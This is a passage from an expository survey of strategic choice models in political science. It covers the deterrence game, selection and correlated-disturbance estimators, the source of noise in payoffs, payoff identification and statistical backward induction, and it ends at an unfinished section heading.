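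All of these patterns occur in the deterrence game. If γ is positive, B's chance of standing firm always rises with z. A's chance of attacking always rises with x₁ and x₂, but whether it rises or falls with z depends on which of A's two payoffs is larger, as in the table above. The chance of war can rise and then fall as z increases. Since the deterrence game is about as simple as a strategic model can be, Signorino and Yilmaz suspect that unconditional monotonicity is the exception in politics.

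Researchers without a formal theory often defend the list of simple hypotheses by saying they have no basis for anything more complicated. Signorino and Yilmaz reply that either the regression does not match the theory the researchers have in mind, or the theory is much cruder than they would like to admit. This seems a little harsh on exploratory work, where a first look at averages can be useful, but it is fair to any article that claims to test a theory of strategic behaviour.

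An analyst could try to avoid the problem by adding the missing products and powers to the regression, but this quickly increases the number of coefficients. With six variables, the linear specification has seven coefficients, including the constant. Adding all squares and pairwise products brings the number to 28, and adding the third-order terms brings it to 84, more than the 58 cases in Huth's 1988 study of deterrence. A polynomial may also fit the curve well without explaining its shape.

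A theory can reduce the number of interaction terms an analyst has to include. In A's decision, the main omitted terms near the averages are z·x₁ and z·x₂, so adding those two products to a logit would correct much of the error. But the analyst needs the game to know which two products to add, and might as well estimate the game once it is written down. Other methodologists later disagreed with that last step, arguing that ordinary regressions are good enough once the analyst has derived the right comparative statics.

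### Selection models

Political scientists already had a standard way to connect two decisions, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s for samples that people choose to enter. In one of his examples, researchers can't infer from migrants' wages what the people who stayed home would have earned by moving, because the two groups differ in ways that surveys don't record, and some of those differences affect wages. Heckman modeled the decision to enter the sample together with the outcome and allowed their error terms to be correlated.

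For two yes-or-no decisions, the usual version is a bivariate probit. A's inclination to attack is a weighted sum of variables, S_A, plus a disturbance. B's inclination to stand firm is another weighted sum, S_B, plus a disturbance. Both disturbances are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, so that

Pr(SQ) = Φ(−S_A)

Pr(BD) = Φ₂(S_A, −S_B, −ρ)

Pr(SF) = Φ₂(S_A, S_B, ρ),

where Φ₂(a, b, r) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation r fall below a and b. If both sums are zero and ρ is zero, A attacks half the time and B stands firm in half of the attacks. With ρ = −0.5, B stands firm in only a third of the attacks, and with ρ = 0.5 in two thirds. Scholars of international conflict took up the method to study, for example, how pairs of states get into disputes and which disputes become wars.

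Limiting conclusions to the sample does not solve the selection problem when the outcome itself affects which cases enter the sample, though Signorino noticed that many of his colleagues thought it did. A medical researcher who tests a drug only on men can avoid the problem by making no claims about women. But in the case Smith described, attackers pick out the defenders likely to give in. If A is more selective about attacking strong defenders than weak ones, military strength will seem to have a smaller effect on a defender's willingness to fight than it really has, even among the defenders that A attacks.

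The bivariate probit allows correlated disturbances, but it does not model A as strategic. S_A is an ordinary weighted sum, so A does not weigh its payoffs by B's likely response, and the model has every flaw of the linear regression.

Signorino's 2002 model therefore combines correlated disturbances with anticipation. Suppose soldiers mutiny in B's army and the data set has no variable for mutinies. The mutiny makes B less able to fight, and news of it makes A keener to attack, so the disturbances are negatively correlated. If A knows about this correlation, it can infer something about B from its own keenness. When ρ = −0.5 and the measured payoffs leave B indifferent, an A whose disturbance is one standard deviation above average should put B's chance of standing firm at 28%. An analyst, who cannot see A's disturbance, would say 50%.

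The outcome probabilities have the same form as in the bivariate probit, but with a cut-off in place of S_A. The cut-off is the value of A's disturbance at which A, after drawing its inferences about B, is indifferent between attacking and not. No formula gives it directly, so a computer has to search for it in every dispute, and again each time the estimation routine tries new weights. Signorino also assumed that A attacks whenever its disturbance is above a single cut-off, which is not always true. Suppose A values a concession at 2 and war at −2, B is indifferent, and ρ is 0.9. A very reluctant A does not attack, but a mildly reluctant one does, because its own reluctance suggests that B will concede. A mildly eager A holds back, and a very eager one attacks anyway, so there are three cut-offs.

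In 350 simulated samples with a true correlation of 0.8, the correlated model recovered the correct values, with an average correlation estimate of 0.803. Signorino then asked how much accuracy an analyst would lose by using a simpler model on such data. He generated 500 samples of 2,000 disputes for each combination of three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and five noise levels, which ran from a tenth to ten times the variance of each measured payoff. He fitted two models to each sample, the bivariate probit, which ignores anticipation, and the strategic probit, which ignores correlation. He scored both by the average distance between their outcome probabilities and the true ones over a grid of 125,000 combinations of the variables.

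The bivariate probit clearly outperformed the strategic probit only when the noise had ten times the variance of the measured payoffs. The two were close at three times the variance, and the strategic probit did better at every lower noise level, even with a correlation of 0.9. The bivariate probit's worst results were also worse than the strategic probit's. Signorino concluded that, ironically, scholars who used selection models to understand the process behind wars had chosen a method suited to data in which that process hardly matters.

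He acknowledged the obvious objection that he had biased the comparison by generating the data from a strategic model. He replied that theories of international conflict mostly assume strategic behaviour, which is true but is not evidence that governments behave strategically. His practical advice was modest, that analysts choosing between two convenient but imperfect programs should choose the one that includes anticipation.

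### Leemann's combined estimator

Many readers seem to have taken this advice as permission to ignore selection. Leemann (2014), in *Strategy and Sample Selection*, checked the 51 works that had cited Signorino's article and found that none had used its correlated model. Some of them said that an ordinary strategic model takes care of selection because it includes A's decision to attack. The model does include that decision, but it fixes at zero the correlation needed to correct the estimates for B.

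Leemann argues that strategic models are more vulnerable to selection bias than ordinary regressions. When the disturbances are correlated but the two sides' measured variables are not, an ordinary selection problem mainly distorts the constant in B's equation. Many researchers can accept this because they care about the other coefficients. In a strategic model, the constant feeds into p_B, which weights all of A's payoffs, so an error in B's equation distorts the estimates for A. The two sides' measured variables also usually overlap, because A's decision depends on the same facts that drive B's.

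His own estimator keeps the bivariate normal probabilities but uses the simple expected payoff for A:

S_A = (1 − p_B) · U_A(BD) + p_B · U_A(SF) − U_A(SQ), with p_B = Φ(U_B(SF) − U_B(BD)).

The estimator assumes that A anticipates B's move but does not know that their disturbances are correlated, so A does not use its own disturbance to improve the forecast. This removes the search for a cut-off and makes the estimator about as easy to run as an ordinary strategic probit. Leemann gives the example of public opinion in B, which might affect both sides, although A cannot tell whether B's government is aware of it.

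| Model | Does A anticipate B's move? | Disturbances | Does A learn about B from its own disturbance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate probit with selection | No | Correlated | No |
| Ordinary strategic probit | Yes | Independent | No |
| Signorino's correlated model | Yes | Correlated | Yes |
| Leemann's estimator | Yes | Correlated | No |

The bivariate probit suits a sequence of choices in which nobody looks ahead, such as a bank that follows a fixed scoring rule and a borrower who later defaults or repays. An ordinary strategic probit is enough when A knows no more about B than the data set records. The two combined models apply when the data set omits something that affects both sides, and the choice between them depends on whether A could have learned from it.

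Leemann compared his estimator with the bivariate probit and the ordinary strategic probit on 20,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 observations each, covering five correlations from −0.9 to 0.9 and four noise levels. When the noise and the measured payoffs had equal variance, the bivariate probit estimated A's payoffs badly and the ordinary strategic probit estimated B's badly, while the combined estimator was close to the truth on both. When the true correlation was zero, so that the combined estimator was unnecessary, it was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary strategic probit, with a typical error of 0.0884 against 0.0866 for one of B's weights. When the noise was small, the two strategic estimators were about equally good. This agrees with Signorino's results, in which the strategic probit also improved as the noise shrank.

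He also generated data in which A does know the correlation, contrary to what his estimator assumes. The estimates were still nearly unbiased, except for a slight bias at very high correlations. The choice between the two combined models therefore matters less in practice, at least for data like these.

Leemann then re-estimated the standard example for strategic models, 282 militarized disputes from the nineteenth century that come with Kenkel and Signorino's software. State A decides whether to escalate, and if it does, state B either capitulates or goes to war. He kept their choice of variables. The estimated correlation was −0.83 and clearly different from zero. A's revisionist aims, such as a claim to territory, became statistically significant, as did its mixed (partly democratic) regime, though the latter only at the 90% level. The estimate of B's baseline willingness to fight also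 rose.

The correlation is strikingly large, but allowing for it raised the share of disputes predicted correctly only from 47.9% to 50.0%, or about six disputes out of 282. A correlation of −0.83 also does not fit well with the assumption that A does not know about it. If the measured payoffs leave both sides evenly balanced, A expects B to fight back half the time, but B fights only 19% of the time when A actually attacks. Governments that had been through a few such crises would surely notice the difference. The negative sign is what one would expect if attackers had some idea of which defenders were weak, which is the situation Signorino's harder model describes.

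If exactly the same variables belong in both sides' payoffs, the estimate of the correlation depends entirely on the assumption that the disturbances are normal. Leemann notes that such complete overlap is rare in published strategic models, where each side usually has some variable of its own. He distributes the estimator as an R package, *StratSel* (Leemann 2025), so the practical obstacle that kept people from using the 2002 model no longer applies.

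### Who runs against an incumbent

Simulations can show what happens if politics follows a game. Comparing both kinds of estimate for the same events helps show how much the choice of method matters with real data. Carson's (2003) doctoral dissertation, *The Electoral Consequences of Position Taking in Congress*, provides both for elections to the US Congress from 1976 to 2000. In the game, an experienced challenger first decides whether to enter the race. In either case, the incumbent then decides whether to run again or retire, so there are four outcomes. Incumbents might retire because they expect a hard fight, and challengers might enter because they expect a retirement.

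The table gives some of the estimates for the House of Representatives, with standard errors in brackets. The two models measure payoffs on different scales, so the signs and standard errors are more useful for comparing them than the size of the coefficients.

| | Strategic probit | Ordinary probit |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenger enters* | | |
| Incumbent's party loyalty on key votes | 0.388 (0.148) | 0.049 (0.145) |
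| Incumbent's spending at the last election (logarithm) | −0.048 (0.019) | 0.053 (0.022) |
| Incumbent's last vote share | −0.004 (0.002) | −0.006 (0.001) |
| *Incumbent retires* | | |
| Member of the minority party | 0.112 (0.051) | 0.022 (0.048) |
| District redrawn | 0.206 (0.098) | 0.025 (0.059) |
| Party leader | −0.083 (0.147) | −0.529 (0.217) |
| Ideological extremity | 0.005 (0.014) | −0.387 (0.129) |

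Incumbents who spent heavily in the last election deter experienced challengers in the strategic model but attract them in the ordinary probit, and the coefficient on spending is statistically significant in both. In the strategic model, challengers also target incumbents who vote loyally with their party, and redistricting and minority status push incumbents to retire. None of these effects shows up in the ordinary probit. An article version, *Strategic Interaction and Candidate Competition in U.S. House Elections* (2003), reports the same contrast on spending, redistricting and minority status for the House elections of the 1990s.

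Carson concludes that the ordinary probit is biased because it ignores strategic behaviour. The two methods give different estimates, but these don't establish which method is right, because nobody knows the true effect of spending in a real election. Part of the difference could also come from the sample, since the ordinary probit for challengers uses 4,304 races and the strategic model uses 5,666.

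The order of moves in the game is also open to question. Order matters in a strategic model because only the first mover has to guess what the other will do. Carson has the challenger move first and says that this loses nothing, because the same four outcomes are possible in either order. Many incumbents announce their retirement before challengers have to commit, and the dissertation allows for this by including an "open seat" variable in the challenger's payoffs. This variable has by far the largest effect in the House estimates, raising the chance of entry by about 50 percentage points. But an open seat normally results from a retirement, which in this game is supposed to be the later move. A tree with the incumbent moving first might have given quite different estimates.

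The finding about spending is relevant to a long dispute over whether a large campaign fund deters rivals. Carson measured what incumbents had spent in the previous election, though he acknowledged that the money they had in hand when challengers were deciding whether to run would have been a better measure. His strategic estimates for the Senate do not show deterrence, since the coefficient on past spending is positive and borderline significant. Goodliffe (2007), who lists a 2005 article by Carson among the studies in this dispute, found that campaign funds had minimal deterrent effect in Senate races. He concluded that the funds were mostly left over from earlier campaigns.

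Carson chose the strategic probit partly because he believed, citing Signorino's 2002 article, that it controls for selection bias. Leemann later pointed out that studies like this are mistaken, because the model assumes independent disturbances. That assumption is doubtful for the House data, which contain no information on scandals. Scandals attract challengers and make incumbents more likely to retire, so omitting them would make the two disturbances positively correlated.

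## 2003: three sources of randomness and the models they imply

The candidates knew about the scandals missing from Carson's data, since a challenger could read about them in the newspaper. Signorino's 1999 model instead assumes that each player's disturbance is hidden from both the other player and the analyst. In 2003 Signorino worked out how the likelihood changes when the noise has a different source.

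### Where the noise comes from

He considered three sources of randomness. The first is agent error, the slips and misjudgements of the 1999 model. The second is private information, where nobody makes mistakes, but each player values the outcomes in ways that only it knows, as when a president secretly dreads a humiliating retreat. The third is regressor error, where the players know each other's payoffs fully and only the analyst's variables ("regressors") are incomplete.

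| Source | What the noise attaches to | Who knows a player's noise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Each available move | That player only |
| Private information | Each outcome | That player only |
| Regressor error | Each outcome | All the players, but not the analyst |

Agent error and private information are assumptions about how well governments choose and what they know, while regressor error is an assumption about the data set.

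Suppose that every disturbance in the deterrence game is normal and independent, with variance σ². From the analyst's point of view, the chance that B prefers standing firm is the same under all three assumptions:

p_B = Φ[(U_B(SF) − U_B(BD)) / (σ√2)].

The differences lie in A's decision. With agent error, A compares its expected payoff from attacking, E_A, with the status quo, and one disturbance attaches to each of the two moves. The two variances add up to 2σ², so

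p_A = Φ[(E_A − U_A(SQ)) / (σ√2)].

With private information, A has a disturbance for each outcome. It does not know whether an attack will lead to war or to a concession, so it weights those two disturbances by their chances, just as it weights the payoffs. The variance of the weighted sum is σ²(p_B² + (1 − p_B)²), and the disturbance on the status quo adds another σ²:

p_A = Φ[(E_A − U_A(SQ)) / (σ√(p_B² + (1 − p_B)² + 1))].

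Only the denominator has changed. It ranges from 1.41σ when B's response is certain to 1.22σ when B is equally likely to choose either response, because the two disturbances then partly cancel out. A's choice is therefore a little less noisy than with agent error, by an amount that varies from dispute to dispute.

With regressor error, A has no expected payoff to calculate because it already knows what B will do. If B would stand firm, A compares war with the status quo, and if B would back down, A compares a concession with the status quo. The analyst, who does not know which case applies, has to average over both:

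p_A = p_B · Φ[(U_A(SF) − U_A(SQ)) / (σ√2)] + (1 − p_B) · Φ[(U_A(BD) − U_A(SQ)) / (σ√2)].

The averaging now happens outside the normal curve instead of inside it. The two terms are also the probabilities of war and of a concession.

The payoffs from the earlier example (0 for the status quo, 2 for a concession, −2 for war and a gain of 0.5 to B from standing firm) give these results when the variance is 1:

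| Source of noise | Status quo | B backs down | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Private information | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Regressor error | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

A attacks about as often in all three rows, but with regressor error it attacks mostly defenders that will give way. Only 13% of the defenders it attacks stand firm, although 64% of all defenders would if attacked. This is the selection problem that Smith described, and it arises here even though every disturbance is independent.

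### The fear of B's unlikely choice

In Signorino's own example, by contrast, war is far more likely when the players know everything. In the terms of the deterrence game, A's payoffs are 0 for the status quo, −10 if B backs down and 1 if B stands firm, and B again gains 0.5 from standing firm. These preferences would be odd for a government, since A is much worse off if B concedes and slightly better off if there is a war. The arithmetic is the same if we swap the labels "backs down" and "stands firm", so that A gains a little from a concession and loses heavily in a war, while B slightly prefers to concede.

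With agent error and a variance of 1, B stands firm with probability 0.64. A's expected payoff from attacking is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × (−10) ≈ −2.98. Dividing by √2 gives −2.11, so A attacks 1.8% of the time, and the chance of reaching SF is 0.018 × 0.64, or about 0.011. With private information, the denominator is 1.24 instead of 1.41, so A attacks 0.8% of the time and the chance of reaching SF is about 0.005. With regressor error, B prefers to stand firm 64% of the time, and when it does, A prefers war to the status quo 76% of the time, so the chance of reaching SF is 0.64 × 0.76, or about 0.485.

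In the first two models, A does not attack because a 36% risk of losing 10 outweighs a 64% chance of gaining 1. A fully informed A avoids that risk because it attacks when B is going to stand firm and stays at home otherwise.

The size of the noise matters too. The table gives the probability of SF for the same payoffs at four levels of noise.

| Variance of each disturbance | Agent error | Private information | Regressor error |
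|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the noise is overwhelming, each player is in effect tossing a coin, and the probability is 0.25 in all three models. When the noise disappears, the probability is 1 in all three, which is the backward induction solution. As the noise shrinks, the probability rises throughout with regressor error, but with the other two sources it first falls almost to zero. At a variance of 10, A's own choice is so erratic that it sometimes attacks regardless of the risk. At a variance of 1, A's choice is consistent enough to take the risk into account, and attacking is still risky because B remains unpredictable.

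### Observational equivalence

Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for everything the analyst could observe, so no amount of data could distinguish them. The three sources of noise imply observationally equivalent models when there is only one decision. If a government is voting on a United Nations resolution, the probability of a yes vote has the same form whether the government made an error, had private reasons, or had public reasons that the data set omits. Analysts can therefore use ordinary probit without specifying the source of the noise.

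When one player makes two decisions, the model depends on when the player learns its own payoffs. Suppose a government first decides whether to intervene in a civil war and then whether to send troops or weapons. If it knows its payoffs from the start, the order of the decisions does not matter, and the probabilities are those of a single choice among three options (a multinomial probit). If it will learn its payoff from sending troops only later, it has to estimate its own future choice. Its later self is then mathematically a second player, and the formulas look like those for A anticipating B.

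With two players, as in the deterrence game, the three models make different predictions. An analyst can therefore in principle use data to identify the source of noise, but one who assumes the wrong source will also get the wrong payoffs. Signorino thought a test could be based on the denominators, which are constant with agent error and variable with private information.

### What the wrong assumption costs

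To see how much choosing the wrong model matters, he simulated the deterrence game with private information and fitted all three models to the simulated data. He drew 2,500 samples of 2,000 observations at each of nine noise levels. These ranged from ten times the variance of each measured variable down to a fifteenth of it.

The agent-error model's estimates were nearly as accurate as those of the private-information model, which was the true model. The regressor-error model's estimates improved as the noise shrank until the variables had about three times the variance of the noise, then got worse. Its outcome probabilities were off by about 0.1 on average, on a distance measure with a maximum of 1.41, and its worst errors kept growing as the noise shrank.

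The gap grows even though all three models have the same solution without noise, partly because some defenders are always close to indifferent. Suppose that B is exactly indifferent, that A's payoffs are −1.5 for a concession and 1 for war, and that the noise is tiny. If A cannot see B's disturbance, it expects −0.25 from attacking and almost never attacks. If A is fully informed, it attacks the half of defenders that are about to stand firm. The probability of war is therefore practically zero in the first case and one half in the second, however small the noise is. Signorino was unsure why the estimates got worse, and suspected that near-certain outcomes also cause numerical problems in the software.

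He added that the private-information model did well because he had used it to generate the data. *Strategic choice model* (2017), a teaching note hosted by Ohio State University, reports the reverse experiment, in a slightly larger game where B responds to either of A's moves. It simulates data from players who know everything, then fits the private-information model. In 200 samples of 2,000 observations each, the estimates of B's weights were accurate, but the estimates of A's four weights averaged about 0.65 in size when the true value was 1. Their signs and relative sizes were right. The shrinkage makes sense because A was reacting to what B was actually going to do, while the fitted formula contains only the probability of it, and the difference ends up as extra noise. The note attributes the shrinkage to the analyst knowing less than the players and to the likelihood being the same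 in both settings. The second reason is wrong, as the formulas above show, because the analyst could have used the regressor-error likelihood.

So in a small game it matters a great deal whether governments know each other's payoffs, and little whether they make mistakes or keep secrets. Political scientists have mostly assumed that governments don't know each other's payoffs, which is probably the better guess for crises between hostile governments. The same assumption is less obviously right for candidates in a congressional race.

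Economists face the same choice when they study which firms enter a market. According to Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2024), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, earlier researchers typically assumed either that firms knew everything about each other's profits or that each knew only its own. Grieco (2014), in *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures*, studied the entry and exit of grocery stores with a model that allows intermediate cases, and found that stricter assumptions could give qualitatively misleading answers about what would happen under different conditions. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2023), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, relaxed the assumptions further, requiring only that players know at least their own payoffs. As a result, the data support a range of payoffs instead of a single estimate.

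Han and colleagues tested the assumption on 1,810 American airline routes from early 2019, asking whether an airline with a hub at one end of a route knows its rivals' profits as well as its own. They rejected this for 2 of 16 types of market under a strict correction for running many tests, and for 7 under a looser one. All the rejections came from large markets or ones where the hub airline had a strong presence. A similar test for crises would be valuable, but conflict data sets seldom contain so many comparable cases.

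### The price of independent disturbances

Signorino's formulas also treat one player's disturbances at different moves as independent. He acknowledged that players in such a model can't learn from each other's behaviour.

Assuming independent disturbances does little harm in the deterrence game, where each player moves only once and B doesn't care about A's payoffs. It does more harm in games like the one in *War and Reason*, where A makes a demand and may later have to decide whether to use force. Suppose that half of all governments would fight if resisted, and that only those governments make demands. If their willingness to fight lasts, B should be certain that A will fight once it has made a demand. With independent disturbances, A in effect gets a new disturbance before its second decision, so B still puts the chance at one half. B therefore learns nothing about A from the demand beyond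 what the measured variables already contain, even though, on most accounts, governments make demands and threats to show resolve.

Signorino defended the assumption most confidently for agent error, since a player that could foresee its own mistakes would avoid them. He thought it might sometimes hold for private information, if players have only a rough idea of what they will want later. Bas, Signorino and Whang (2013), in *Knowing One's Future Preferences*, describe circumstances that make this more plausible, such as a long gap between decisions, a change of decision makers or an unexpected event. Their model also allows for degrees of foresight by including a correlation between A's disturbances at its two moves. The correlation is 0 if the first disturbance reveals nothing about the second, and 1 if A knows its later payoffs exactly, as in the signalling games that other researchers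 were estimating by then.

### Letting the noise vary

All these models also assume the same amount of noise for every government. In *Measuring Uncertainty in International Relations*, Muhammet Bas (2012) showed that ignoring differences in noise can bias the estimates. He proposed a strategic probit in which the variance of the disturbances depends on measured variables, which allows for unequal variances (heteroskedasticity). One use he suggested was measuring how far currency speculators depart from their best choices.

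Unequal noise changes both players' behavior, even when their measured payoffs stay the same. In the running example with agent error, B stands firm 64% of the time and A attacks 35% of the time. If B's disturbances have four times the variance, B stands firm only 57% of the time, and A, knowing this, attacks 42% of the time.

In *Democratic Inefficiency?* (2012), Bas tested whether democratic leaders make worse foreign policy decisions. He applied the deterrence game to pairs of national leaders between 1919 and 1999, keeping all the conflicts and a random sample of the peaceful cases. He let the variance of agent error depend on regime type, major power status, and the leader's age and time in office. Democracies had higher error variance in all five versions of the model. In one version, moving from the most autocratic score to the most democratic raised the variance by 32% for potential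 initiators. The same change more than doubled the variance for targets in every version. Major powers had higher variance as initiators and lower variance as targets, which his theory did not predict.

The models with unequal variances fitted significantly better than those with equal variances. They correctly predicted about 84% of outcomes, compared with 77% for always guessing the most common outcome. The effects on individual decisions are modest, though. If a government would take its better option 80% of the time, a 32% larger variance lowers that to 77%, and doubling the variance lowers it to 72%.

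Bas interprets the extra noise as a tendency to choose policies that are bad for citizens, because democratic leaders have to follow a public that is sometimes mistaken. This interpretation assumes that the noise is agent error. If it were private information, the same estimates would mean that democracies have more varied and less visible interests, which their leaders pursue without error. Bas considered a similar explanation for major powers, whose interests may be more diverse. Signorino's simulation suggests that the two interpretations are very hard to tell apart using outcomes from a game this small.

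Choice probabilities depend only on the size of the payoffs relative to the noise, so democracies that make more mistakes look the same as democracies that care less about every factor in the data set, such as troop numbers, alliances and distance. Bas estimated a 37% chance that Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980 was the wrong choice, compared with an average of about 6% for decisions of that kind. The 37% reflects how weakly the variables in the model favored one option over the other, not the fact that the attempt failed. A decision made for strong reasons that the data set omits would look just as doubtful.

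## 2003 to 2015: which payoffs the data can identify

Bas's difficulty with democracies comes from a limit on every strategic choice model. If two sets of payoffs imply the same choice probabilities in all circumstances, the data cannot distinguish between them, and the payoffs are not identified. Lewis and Schultz (2003) studied this problem for a crisis bargaining game in *Revealing Preferences*. They concluded that an analyst generally needs several restrictions, meaning assumptions that fix a payoff or keep a variable out of it, to infer what states want from their observed moves. In the same year Signorino advised analysts to consider identification carefully when deciding which constants and variables go into which payoff.

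### Zeros and units

In the deterrence game, A's inclination to attack is

(1 − p_B) · U_A(BD) + p_B · U_A(SF) − U_A(SQ).

Adding 5 to all three payoffs raises the value of the status quo by 5. It also raises the value of an attack by 5, because the two probabilities sum to one. Payoffs of 5, 7 and 3 therefore produce the same behaviour as the 0, 2 and −2 of the running example, so the analyst has to choose one outcome as the reference point and set its payoff to zero.

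The choice is arbitrary, but it can change the signs of the estimates. Suppose that each unit of trade between the two states adds 1 to A's payoff from the status quo, 3 to its payoff from a concession and nothing to its payoff from war. Three analysts with unlimited data and different reference points would estimate these weights on trade:

| Reference point | Status quo | B backs down | War |
|---|---|---|---|
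| Status quo | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| B backs down | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| War | 1 | 3 | 0 |

All three rows imply the same behaviour, even though trade seems to make A dislike peace in the second row and like it in the third. Only the gaps between outcomes are the same in every row. For example, a unit of trade raises A's payoff from a concession by 3 relative to its payoff from war.

B's payoffs have the same problem. If an ally raises B's gain from standing firm, the ally may be making war less bad for B or backing down more shameful. The data fit both explanations, but an analyst who sets B's payoff from backing down to zero will attribute the whole effect to war.

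B's payoff for the status quo never enters the model, so no data on this game can reveal it. One government might be ruined by any attack, however it responded, while another might welcome an attack because it rallies the public. If both gain 0.5 from standing firm instead of backing down, they respond to attacks in the same way, and A treats them in the same way. An analyst can estimate how often B's resolve deters A but not how much B benefits from peace. If B also moved before A, the value of peace to B could affect that earlier move, and the analyst could learn something about that value.

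By convention, analysts also measure each player's payoffs relative to that player's own noise. If the estimated weight on disputed territory is 2 for A and 1 for B, A may care more about the territory or may choose more consistently. Comparing how much they care requires assuming that both players are equally noisy.

An analyst who knows the payoffs can instead fix them and estimate the noise, as laboratory researchers do. According to RDocumentation's *egame12*, a manual page for software that fits the deterrence game, the user can, for example, fix A's payoffs at −1 for the status quo, 0 for a concession and −1.4 for war, and B's gain from standing firm at 0.1. The program then estimates either one noise level for both players or one for each. Another example on the page estimates the payoffs as well and lets the noise vary with the balance of forces, much as Bas let it vary with regime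 type. It omits the constant from the noise equation, since a constant would only rescale every payoff.

### Statistical backward induction

The other limits on identification are easier to see in a procedure that Bas, Signorino and Walker (2007), in *Statistical Backwards Induction*, proposed for a practical reason. Signorino's program STRAT could handle only six or seven simple games, and anybody with a different game had to write and maximise a likelihood from scratch. Their alternative, statistical backward induction (SBI), needs only ordinary logit or probit and the ability to multiply two columns of data. It follows the order in which a game theorist would solve the game:

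1. Take the disputes in which A attacked, and run a logit of B's response on the variables in B's payoffs.
2. Use the result to calculate p_B for every dispute, including those in which A held back.
3. Build the columns −X_SQ, X_BD(1 − p_B) and X_SF p_B, where X_SQ stands for the variables in A's payoff for the status quo, and X_BD and X_SF for those in its payoffs for a concession and for war.
4. Run a logit of A's decision on these columns for all disputes, without adding a separate constant.

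The column notation comes from Crisman-Cox, Gasparyan and Signorino (2023), *Detecting and Correcting for Separation in Strategic Choice Models*. The coefficients from the last step are the weights in A's payoffs and have the same meaning as in the full model. If X_SF has a weight of 0.7, a one-unit increase in it raises A's payoff from war by 0.7.

The method works because p_B is the only part of A's formula that logit can't handle directly. Once the analyst has an estimate of p_B for each dispute, the formula becomes a weighted sum of known columns, which is the form logit requires. In a longer game, the analyst repeats the last two steps for each earlier move, using the fitted probabilities from all the later moves.

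SBI depends on the disturbances being independent. If they are not, the attacked defenders in the first logit would not be typical, and the resulting bias would pass through p_B into A's estimates. Bas and colleagues also note that SBI suits models with agent error, not private information, and that the two kinds of model differ more as the game tree grows. SBI cannot handle games in which players move simultaneously or learn about each other from earlier moves, because those games have no last move that the analyst can estimate by itself.

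### What the columns reveal

Suppose that the analyst puts the same variable x, perhaps the distance between the two states, into all three of A's payoffs. In every dispute, whatever the value of p_B,

−x + x(1 − p_B) + x p_B = 0.

The three columns always sum to zero, so the analyst can add any number to all three weights without changing A's predicted behaviour in any dispute, and infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. The rule also applies to constants, because a constant is a variable that always equals 1, so at most two of A's three payoffs can include one. An analyst who breaks the rule in a hand-written full-information program may get meaningless estimates that depend on where the computer stopped.

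Taking the variable out of one payoff solves the problem without assuming anything about the world, because it only sets a reference point, as in the trade example. Taking it out of a second payoff adds an assumption that could be false. In the specification used earlier for the 1999 model, the value of the disputed land affected A's payoff from a concession but not its payoff from war, which amounts to assuming that A does not expect to win the land by fighting.

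A different problem arises when p_B is the same in every dispute. If B always stands firm with probability 0.5, a variable that appears in A's payoffs for both a concession and war produces two identical columns. At any other fixed probability, one column is a multiple of the other. The logit can then estimate only the average

(1 − p_B) · (weight for a concession) + p_B · (weight for war),

and cannot separate the two. With constants only and p_B at 0.5, payoffs of 2 and −2, payoffs of 0 and 0, and payoffs of 10 and −10 all make A attack half the time. An A that badly wants a concession and dreads war behaves just like an A that does not care what happens.

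The data can still identify the coefficients on variables that appear in only one of the two payoffs, because 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂ are different columns. They can't identify the constants or anything else the two payoffs share, so they can't establish whether A prefers a concession to war.

In practice p_B is never exactly constant, but it might run only from 0.45 to 0.55 if the analyst has found nothing that predicts B's behaviour well. The columns are then nearly multiples of each other, and the estimates have huge standard errors. Even an analyst who plans to use full-information maximum likelihood (FIML) can use SBI to check for this problem. After the first logit, and before estimating any of A's payoffs, the analyst can look at the spread of p_B and test whether any of A's columns is a linear combination of the others.

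### A variable that matters only to B

To separate A's payoffs for war and for a concession, the analyst therefore needs something that shifts p_B. When A's payoffs contain only constants and the status quo is worth zero, the logarithm of the odds that A attacks is

U_A(BD) + p_B · [U_A(SF) − U_A(BD)].

This is a straight line in p_B, and its slope is A's payoff for war minus its payoff for a concession. In the 2,000 made-up disputes described earlier, an ally raised p_B from 0.27 to 0.82 and lowered the log-odds of attack from 0.92 to −1.27. The slope is therefore −4, which is A's payoff of −2 for war minus its payoff of 2 for a concession.

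If an ally can also change A's payoff from war, the same records fit an A that values a concession and war equally, at 0.92 each, and loses 2.69 if it has to fight a defender with an ally. B's resolve makes no difference to this A, which attacks defenders with allies less often only because it dislikes fighting coalitions. The other A, the one that the theory of deterrence describes, cares about allies only because they make B more likely to resist. Both imply exactly the same attack rates, 72% when B has no ally and 22% when it has one.

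With one more variable, the analyst could decide between them. Suppose that an approaching election makes B's government more willing to fight and does not otherwise matter to A. The analyst can then compare how often A attacks allied defenders shortly before elections and at other times. If A attacks less often before elections, B's likely response must matter to A. Economists call the assumption that the election affects A only through B's response an exclusion restriction. If the analyst has only one such restriction, the records cannot confirm it. An election might also matter to A directly, for instance if A expects the next government to be easier to deal with.

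Without any such variable, an analyst may still get estimates, because p_B is nonlinear. Suppose that z, the balance of forces, is the only variable in the model and affects both B's resolve and A's satisfaction with the status quo. A's columns are then −z, 1 − p_B and p_B. Since p_B is an S-shaped function of z, no column is an exact linear combination of the others, and the software will report results without a warning.

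These results depend on the slight bend in the curve relating p_B to z. If z runs evenly from −1 to 1 and has a weight of 1 in B's payoff, p_B runs from 0.27 to 0.73, and a straight line in z accounts for 99.96% of its variation. The standard error on the difference between A's payoffs for war and for a concession is then roughly fifty times what it would be if a variable unrelated to z moved p_B by the same amount. If z runs from −4 to 4, the straight line still accounts for 97% of the variation, and the standard error is between five and six times what it would be with the unrelated variable. The shape of the bend also depends entirely on the analyst's assumption that the disturbances are logistic. Leemann's estimate of the correlation has the same weakness when both sides' payoffs contain the same variables.

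### One likelihood or two regressions

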